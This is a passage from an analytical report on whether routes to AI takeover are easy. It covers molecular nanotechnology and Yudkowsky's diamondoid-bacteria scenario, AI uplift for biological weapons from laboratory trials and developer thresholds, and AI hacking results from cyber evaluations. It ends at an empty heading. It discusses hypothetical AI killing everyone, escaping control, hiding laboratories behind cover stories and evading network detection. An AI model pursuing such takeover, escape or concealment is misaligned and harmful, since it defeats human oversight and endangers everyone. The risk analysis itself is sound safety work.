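An estimator can check a list of routes to takeover for gaps by asking other people to write their own lists before they see it. If they keep naming plausible routes that the original lacks, "all others" should get a substantial share of the total. The same exercise works for ways of surviving.

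One group can estimate the chance of takeover from a detailed list of routes, while a similar group estimates the chance of no takeover from an equally detailed list of safeguards. The two estimates should add up to 100%. If they are 60% and 70%, the extra 30 points come from the lists, not from anything the groups know about AI.

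## Is nanotechnology easy?

The nanotechnology in takeover stories does not exist, unlike viruses, hacking and robots, which an AI would only have to use better than people do. Whether nanotechnology is easy depends on whether anyone could build it at all and, if so, how many attempts an AI would need.

### Molecular manufacturing

Most of what people call nanotechnology has little to do with takeover. Open Philanthropy, which reviewed the subject in the mid-2010s, gives the examples of carbon nanotubes and DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into a planned shape. Neither lets anyone manufacture large objects to order. In molecular manufacturing, tiny machines would do this by following a data file and joining molecules, with atomic precision, into objects big enough to hold.

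The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea of nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and made the technical case for it in *Nanosystems* (1992). The machines described in the second book would position reactive molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom, and each would perform more than a million operations a second. Together they would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

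Drexler calculated that such a production system could also double itself in that time. At one doubling every 10,000 seconds, a kilogram of machinery becomes about 400 kilograms in a day and a million tonnes in three and a half days, as long as materials and energy last. The technology appeals to writers of takeover stories because an AI with one working factory would soon have as many as it needed.

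### Yudkowsky's story

Yudkowsky tells the best-known version in *AGI Ruin* (2022). An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone unaware that an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a crude factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic devices with bonds as strong as those in diamond. These copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, drift around the world, enter people's blood and kill everybody at the same moment. In the older version that Grace quoted in her *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, the AI might control the first factory with sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.

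Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence would do at least this well. Even so, the story depends on at least eight claims:

- An AI can design proteins that assemble themselves into a machine.
- Companies make and deliver the proteins without noticing anything wrong.
- Somebody mixes them correctly without knowing what they are for.
- The resulting machine follows outside instructions.
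- It can build machines out of much stronger materials than protein.
- Those machines can feed and copy themselves outdoors.
- They can reach almost everyone unnoticed and attack together.
- All of this works with very few failures.

The claim about the person with the beaker is one of the easiest to accept. That person may not know what the mixture is for, just as a baker can make a cake without knowing about the surprise party. One person who replied to Grace pointed out that plenty of people already buy chemicals online, mix them according to instructions and swallow them.

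A blogger's reply to Yudkowsky, *Contra EY* (2022), objected mainly to the last claim, which the story never states. Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive, so an AI that could build it would need skills that carried over from very different problems. This describes what such an AI would need, but it isn't evidence that any AI could get a new kind of factory right within a few attempts.

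### What living cells prove

Every living thing is full of molecular machines, which is the best evidence that such machines are possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside cells at up to 200 steps a second. Algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes, like those in all cells, build whatever protein the genetic instructions specify. So tiny machines can follow instructions and copy themselves outdoors.

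The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution used these weaker forces because it works by small accidents, and a loosely held structure can change slightly and still function. Evolution also cannot make several changes at once if each is useless without the others. A giraffe's throat nerve, for example, runs down the neck and back up, a detour of some fifteen feet that no single mutation could remove. An engineer can redesign the whole structure at once, so there may be strong, fast machines that evolution could never produce.

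This explains why such machines might not have evolved, but it doesn't show that they would work. Strong bonds are a disadvantage in any machine that must pick things up and let go of them, because they make letting go harder. *Grey goo is unlikely* also argues that microscopic machines that outdo living cells would have trouble getting materials, since the growth of algae often depends on how much iron they can find. Yudkowsky's machines would consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which are easy to get, so this objection matters only if they also need a little metal, as algae do.

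Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who used DNA and simple arithmetic in 1959 to argue that all the world's books could fit into a speck of dust. A modern memory card holds about a fifty-seventh as much as he calculated. The prediction was impressive, but engineers took more than sixty years to get that close.

### Smalley's objection and the official reviews

Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and the two debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley thought a machine could not place atoms in arbitrary positions, because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and so could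 not make many of the materials Drexler hoped to make.

None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought this exchange had settled the matter. Drexler was right that ribosomes show molecular assembly is possible. But Smalley's point about water is a problem for Yudkowsky's story, in which a wet protein machine has to build a dry one as strong as diamond. Richard Jones, a physicist who took part in Open Philanthropy's review, was sceptical of that step.

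At the request of Congress, the US National Academies considered molecular manufacturing in 2006, in four pages of a longer report. According to Open Philanthropy, they identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations. They thought nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or products of such systems, and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, though it cited very little work on the subject.

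The five people Open Philanthropy spoke to generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle. Drexler and his fellow advocate Chris Phoenix thought a powerful version might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement about how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer.

### Ten months with a diamond surface

One group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, tried to build a molecular factory. The computational physicist titotal (2023) tells its history in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. The collaboration began in the early 2000s, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, and its website, *Nanofactory*, credits Drexler with the "preliminary case" for feasibility. The group planned to build diamond by pressing carbon onto a surface with a tiny tool, and then to run huge numbers of these tools in parallel. They hoped to have commercial factories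 by 2030.

Nearly all their work was theoretical. One typical paper simulated a tool that carries two carbon atoms to a diamond surface, bonds them to it and withdraws. The atoms bonded readily to the surface, but the lowest-energy outcome was for them to come away with the tool when it withdrew. A version of the tool with a germanium tip failed to leave them behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Two loaded tools would also fuse if they touched. These problems look a lot like the "sticky fingers" problem Smalley described.

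In a later and more detailed simulation, the germanium tool worked every time. titotal found this hard to believe, but a reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* suggested that the vibration of the atoms, which the first simulation seemed to leave out, might explain the difference. Both results are for a single placement, and a factory would need an enormous number of them. If each placement works one time in five, the chance of ten successes in a row is about one in ten million. Even at 99.99% reliability, the chance of 10,000 in a row is 37%, so a factory would also need a way to find and correct its mistakes.

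Only one experimental team joined the project. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months with only a few blurry images of the surface. His team could not have told whether they had placed an atom on it. Repairing the microscope's tip was part of the difficulty. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. Moriarty then had much more success with silicon, producing a tiny mechanical switch, but the project never placed any carbon on diamond.

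titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of factory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. Ten bad months in one laboratory are thin evidence for a figure like that, and the project had less money than it wanted. They are better evidence that theorists can overlook a practical obstacle that stops the work completely. Some research also continued in private. A biographical note in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* describes a company that two leading advocates of diamond-based nanotechnology were working for in 2008, and that the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. Companies need not publish what they find, so a lack of papers doesn't prove a lack of progress.

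### Why simulation cannot replace the laboratory

An AI could avoid this kind of setback if it could calculate in advance exactly what its molecules would do. The Schrödinger equation, which governs their behavior, has been in textbooks for decades, but it is hard to solve for more than a few electrons.

Electrons repel one another, so a physicist cannot work out where each one will be separately. An exact description needs a number for every possible combination of positions. Suppose a computer divides space into only ten points in each direction, which gives 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, possible positions for each electron. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them:

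1,000^28 = 10^84 combinations

That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could store the description, let alone calculate with it. Every extra electron makes the description a thousand times longer.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, keeps track of how densely electrons fill each part of space instead of every combination of positions. Its simplest version takes about a thousand times longer when the number of electrons rises tenfold. A more accurate method, called GW, takes about ten thousand times longer. If the simple version needs one minute for 100 electrons on a small supercomputer, the times are roughly these:

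| Electrons | Simple approximation | More accurate approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Neither method is exact. For example, both make errors in calculating a material's band gap, which determines, among other things, the colour of an LED. The simple approximation is often wrong by a factor of two or more, and even the best version of the slower method is off by about 8% for diamond, which has a very simple structure. That is good enough for some purposes, but whether the carbon tool works depends on which of two arrangements has slightly less energy. A small error can reverse the answer, so somebody has to do the experiment to find out.

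However, an AI would not have to solve the equation exactly. Protein folding is also hopelessly difficult if a computer tries every possibility, yet AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many proteins well. Similarly, attackers who cannot break a code mathematically may still find the key by timing how long a machine takes to use it. A proof that one method is too slow does not rule out faster methods that nobody has considered. But AlphaFold learned from known proteins, and nobody has data on working nanofactories.

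### The price of an experiment

If calculation is not enough, the AI has to build things, see what goes wrong and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but doubt that it would slow a superintelligence down much, since they expect it to think at least 10,000 times faster than people.

How easy nanotechnology would be for an AI depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a project needs 200 rounds of experiments, each depending on the last, and every round takes two weeks of thought and one week in the laboratory. People would need 600 weeks, or about eleven and a half years. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would save almost all of the thinking time but would still need 200 weeks, or nearly four years, for the laboratory work. If robots cut that work to a day per round, the project would take less than seven months. So fast thinking helps most when it reduces the number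 of rounds, and nobody knows how many it would eliminate.

A patient AI might accept a delay of years, but a secret laboratory needs premises, supplies, staff and a cover story, any of which could make somebody suspicious. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a sudden dangerous advance was very unlikely to surprise a close observer of the field, unless it came from a secret programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. An AI in charge of a company's research would have an easier time, because it could do many of its experiments openly and give an innocent reason for them.

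### Assembly, protein design and automated laboratories

Researchers can already move individual atoms and molecules. IBM spelled out its initials in xenon atoms in 1990, and by 2003 researchers could move chosen silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. A British team has made a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up another molecule, moves it and puts it down. Chemists have raced molecular "cars" at up to 300 nanometres an hour. These devices make single movements under close human control, and none of them is close to building a copy of itself.

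Protein design has advanced faster, and it matters more to Yudkowsky's story because his first factory is made of proteins. In 2022 *Contra EY* objected that AlphaFold predicted only one fixed shape for each protein and ignored the metals and other molecules attached to it. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, covers many combinations of proteins with such molecules. The biochemist David Baker shared that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing entirely new proteins by computer. These advances make the first claim in the story more believable. However, designers still have to make and test batches of candidates to find the ones that work, and a protein that holds its shape or sticks to a target is far simpler than a factory that follows instructions.

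Automated laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, could shorten each round of testing. They suit standard procedures such as mixing liquids and measuring the result, but Moriarty's problem was that nobody had a reliable procedure to automate. titotal also points out that an AI would have to get a very large robotic laboratory built without nanotechnology to help.

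### Possible is not the same as easy

The existence of living cells makes it almost certain that some powerful form of nanotechnology is possible. We don't yet know whether machines with diamond-like bonds could be much better than cells. But even if they could, that would not make nanotechnology easy, which would require an AI to be able to produce it within months and with few failures.

History suggests that the first version of a technology takes a long time. *Contra EY* notes that Moderna produced the first batch of its Covid-19 vaccine 45 days after the virus was sequenced, but that 36 years passed between the first synthetic messenger RNA and the first mass-produced vaccine based on it. The Wright brothers took four years to build their aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. A nanofactory would be more like the first aeroplane than the latest vaccine, and *Contra EY* estimates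 that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could manage without human labour. That is probably too long, because human inventors run out of money, lose interest and wait for one another, delays that an AI might avoid. Still, Moderna could move so quickly only because other people had already made most of the mistakes.

Whether nanotechnology is possible may matter less than whether an AI could build it easily. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that Yudkowsky's machines are possible and, if they are, a 5% chance that an AI could build them easily. The chance of both is 4%. Proof that the machines are possible would raise it only to 5%. Evidence that an AI needs very few experiments to build them could raise it much further.

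The most useful test would therefore be to have an AI design molecular machines, publish its predictions before anyone makes them, and count how many work the first time. Sceptics should become considerably more worried if a protein machine with several moving parts worked as predicted in the first batch, and more worried still if it then built something out of a stronger material. A tool that successfully placed a hundred consecutive pairs of carbon atoms on diamond would answer much of Smalley's objection. Believers should become less confident if AI designers with plenty of money and robots still needed thousands of attempts to make one simple machine, and if better AI models did not reduce that number.

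If the sceptics are right about nanotechnology, an AI could still try other methods. But in Yudkowsky's story, nanotechnology both kills everyone without warning and gives the AI its own industry that needs no human workers. An AI without it would have to find another way to do each.

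## Are biological weapons easy?

A biological weapon could kill a great many people without warning, which is one of the two jobs nanotechnology does in Yudkowsky's story. The AI would not have to invent a new kind of machine, because pathogens already exist and copy themselves. It would still need the knowledge, the materials, the laboratory skill, a way to release the pathogen, and a way to stay ahead of the public-health response. To kill everyone, it would also have to reach everyone, which no pandemic has ever done.

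Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* makes the sceptical case by multiplying probabilities. If seven steps in sequence each have a 50% chance of working, all seven will succeed less than 1% of the time. AI helps mainly with research and planning, so on this view the physical steps keep the overall chance low. This conclusion depends on AI leaving most of the steps as hard as before. If AI raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 8%. A team's chances should also rise with each step it completes.

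Most of the published evidence concerns novices. It is relevant to a superintelligence because the person with the beaker in Yudkowsky's story is a novice, even though the superintelligence is not. Studies of novices who take advice from AI models show how well an expert adviser can work through unskilled people.

### What AI models know

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote a 322-question test on what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test. The latest AI models scored between 55% and 61% without human help.

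*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift, or how much more people can do with AI help than with other tools. The participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments and spent up to 13 hours on a single computer-based task. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. The study was small, with ten people doing all the written and multiple-choice tests and 47 others doing the programming tasks.

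Biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies have had similar results in conversation. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises what several of them told the New York Times. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask it". The companies replied that such answers repeat public information and don't enable real harm. Lack of knowledge now looks like the weakest obstacle, at least for pathogens that scientists have already studied.

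### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of whether this knowledge helps people do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the newest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

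Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of everything in stock, including things they did not need, but no instructions and no technical help from staff. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use as a tool.

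Before the results came out, 77 superforecasters, virologists and biosecurity experts predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
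| Virologists | 40% | 30% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest from the truth. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it was to learn.

The percentages represent four people and five people, so they are weak evidence of how the groups differed. If AI models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added after seeing the data. It estimated that the AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a cut of about a quarter) to 2.62. It also gave an 86% chance that they helped at least a little.

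Other measures also point to modest help. In the AI group, 69% kept cells alive, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence" that the models did not have a large effect on completing the whole sequence, which is about as much as the data can support.

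### Bad advice or unskilled hands

How far the result applies to later models depends on why the novices failed. Better advice would not have helped much if they lacked manual skill, but if the advice was wrong, better models could change the result quickly.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials for the DNA task, but only 29 used both the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) finished the task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. Many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones.

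If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been more able in other ways. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly written questions better. A new trial might therefore show a larger uplift, though finishing an experiment takes more than correct advice.

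Some of the evidence still suggests that manual skill is a limiting factor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching somebody do it. People who used the models more were no better at keeping cells alive.

The trial also made the work easier than it would be in real life. Participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory, join the tasks into one continuous project or release anything. The trial included no experts, who ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer, so the 1.4-fold estimate should not be applied to them. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with experts.

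### The argument from tacit knowledge

Long before chatbots, some scholars argued that getting instructions was not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Scientists also rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and have trouble writing down. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University extended the argument from individual skill to organisation. She found that the way a weapons programme organises and manages its people can advance or obstruct the work. She saw the same obstacles in large state programmes, in South Africa's smaller one, and in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Secrecy makes matters worse, because people who cannot talk freely have trouble passing on what they know.

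Predictions that ignored these obstacles have a poor record. In 2008, an American commission warned of an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon (Adalja 2015, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*), but no mass-casualty biological attack followed.

Other scholars thought that biology was becoming "de-skilled" as better tools made expert techniques routine. The New Atlantis (2011) set out both positions. Its evidence for tacit knowledge included a journal that had published videos of experiments since 2006, because writing could not capture the details. But a video also passes those details on to its viewers, which may be why the novices in the 2025 trial valued YouTube highly.

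In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) have since argued that the term "tacit knowledge" covers too much. They rank laboratory skills by how long each takes to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a teacher and weeks without one, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but say that the simplest kinds of misuse don't require it.

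The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI managed to keep cells alive, supposedly a classic example of tacit skill. Very few completed the whole sequence. Basic techniques seem learnable, but getting several difficult things right within eight weeks is much harder.

An AI might supply the missing judgement through advice and use machines for the physical work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks, researchers had an AI model write instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a standard DNA procedure. The code needed corrections after the model saw error messages, but the procedure then worked in all three attempts. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can also begin to use specialised biology software. Both results concern short, well-defined tasks.

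Ouagrham-Gormley's point about organisation may be the weaker part of her argument, because a thousand copies of one AI could share everything they learned without meetings, rivalries or fear of informers. They would face organisational problems only with their human helpers, who would have to do unfamiliar work well without learning what it was for.

### Where developers draw the line

Developers also test their own models and apply stricter safeguards to those that cross a threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its new ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could provide such help. Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year. All three companies could no longer rule out such help, which is a much weaker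 claim than having shown that their models can provide it.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

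CB-2 has become harder for Anthropic to rule out. In June 2026 the company described its decision on Claude Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, with teams of experts. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, while their equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2,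 but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have been enough.

The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test is more demanding. A model can fall short of it and still greatly help a team that already has some experts.

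Some trained people are apparently interested in such help. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development".

### Materials, release and the response

Anthropic tries to keep knowledge from attackers by blocking most biology research requests to the public version of its strongest model, Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a separate programme through which vetted organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Blocking requests can stop a terrorist who needs a chatbot's help, though one expert quoted by SFist compared current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". It would do little against an AI that had escaped and was working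 for itself.

An AI seeking a biological weapon would still have to obtain materials, which gives outsiders a chance to notice. Companies sell synthetic DNA, and other laboratories will do parts of the work for a fee. Many DNA suppliers check the customer's identity and compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. A careless supplier weakens this defence for everyone, and comparing orders with known organisms works less well against new designs.

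ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. A lone attacker may fail for lack of information or materials, whereas governments mostly have to deter a state programme because they cannot block it. An AI that works through strangers it hires online has the same trouble getting materials as a lone attacker, however much it knows, while one that already runs a drug company's research has more in common with a state.

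Releasing a pathogen is another engineering problem, which the trial did not test. A pathogen that works in a laboratory may not survive outside or spread as intended, and an attacker has few ways to find out without revealing the plan.

The harm from a release depends heavily on how soon somebody notices it. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found a month earlier is about a thousand times smaller. Well-fitting respirators and filtered air protect people from an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it, which vaccines cannot do. Buterin's proposed defences combine measures of this kind. They protect people only if somebody has paid for them beforehand, and SFist reports that the Trump administration has cut some oversight and biodefence funding and left key posts empty.

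### From a pandemic to extinction

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters about a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Extinction would require about 80,000 times as many deaths, and the last few deaths would be much harder to cause than the first.

The simplest textbook model of an epidemic shows part of the reason. It assumes that everyone mixes evenly, that nobody starts out immune, and that people never change their behaviour. Let R be the number of people whom each infected person infects at the start. As the disease spreads, infected people increasingly meet others who have already had it, so the epidemic dies out before it reaches everyone. The share who escape infection, s, satisfies this equation:

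s = e^(−R × (1 − s))

For a world of 8 billion people, it gives these results:

| R | Share never infected | People never infected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 480 million |
| 6 | 0.25% | 20 million |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 2,400 |

A disease with an R of 15 would be about as contagious as measles. Even then, a couple of thousand people escape infection in the model, and its assumptions are unrealistically pessimistic. People stay at home when their neighbours start dying. Some live on remote islands or in communities that avoid outsiders, and others are at sea or on polar bases. As Vermeer of RAND pointed out, even an extremely lethal pathogen would leave many people alive.

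An attacker could release several pathogens, and RAND's extinction study did not dismiss this possibility. But a community that escapes one pathogen by isolating itself will probably escape the others too, so multiplying their separate effects overstates the danger. Even the AI in *AI 2027* needs drones to kill the survivors.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites an estimate that an imported disease killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. The disease helped destroy the Aztec empire, but descendants of its people still live in Mexico.

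Mirror life might be an exception. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Such bacteria might spread through the environment without passing from person to person, in which case isolation would give much less protection. They could also damage food supplies. The scientists urged researchers not to create these organisms, which they thought were at least a decade away and would require large investments. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the warning rests on reasoning from what biologists know about ordinary ones.

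### A trial that could settle the novice question

A good test of whether AI now gives novices a large uplift would repeat the 2025 trial with current models and far more people. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial needs about 470 people in each group, six times the original group size, for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10%. About 50 in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 25%. Participants should be properly trained to use the models, and should have to set up the laboratory and connect the tasks themselves, still using a harmless virus.

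The main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of people who can organise them, rather than money. A member of the original team, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, says the first trial cost $1.9 million and that adding another model to a study is straightforward. The writer would like new trials about every six months, partly because companies released four leading models during the first.

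After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the chance at 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and at 1.3% even if half of all novices could do the work.

The forecasters evidently thought other obstacles would remain even if many more people had the skill. One of these is motive. As Transformer points out, few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the expertise. This is a good reason to expect few terrorist attacks, but it doesn't protect against an AI that already wants to kill people.

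Even a clear result about novices would not show how much AI helps experts or whether it can design something new that works. METR's writer expects trials of expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Release and the public-health response would also remain uncertain, since nobody can ethically test either with a dangerous pathogen and a real population.

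## Is hacking easy?

An AI doesn't need a laboratory to hack, and it loses very little if an attempt fails. The evidence for hacking is also better than for nanotechnology or engineered pathogens, because in 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into real companies without anyone intending it.

To take over by hacking, an AI would have to find a flaw in some software, use it to break into a network, keep control of the network unnoticed, and turn that control into power over physical things. Most tests measure only the first two steps. Staying unnoticed matters because people can disconnect a computer once they know that someone else controls it. An AI might also get into software by pressuring the people who maintain it, but that is manipulation rather than hacking.

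### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

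In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven earlier models and found that results improved with larger computing budgets, with no sign of levelling off.

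AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

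Nobody can say how much better, because the test is now almost too easy for the models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

The simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. They have no staff watching for intruders and lack much of the usual defensive software. The model starts with access to the network and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

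### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI has tested models against better-protected software. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

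OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main tests. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. The operating system took up to 12 hours.

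Astra did less well in tests by Irregular, an outside security company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its own tests, OpenAI gave Astra source code and let it use up to 64 helper agents at once, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's definition also refers to "many" systems, but its published expert tests cover two.

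Both sets of results show that AI can now find serious, previously unknown flaws by itself. They provide much less evidence about whether it can stay hidden. On Irregular's evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so a large improvement in finding and exploiting flaws came with almost no improvement in evasion.

### The attack on Hugging Face

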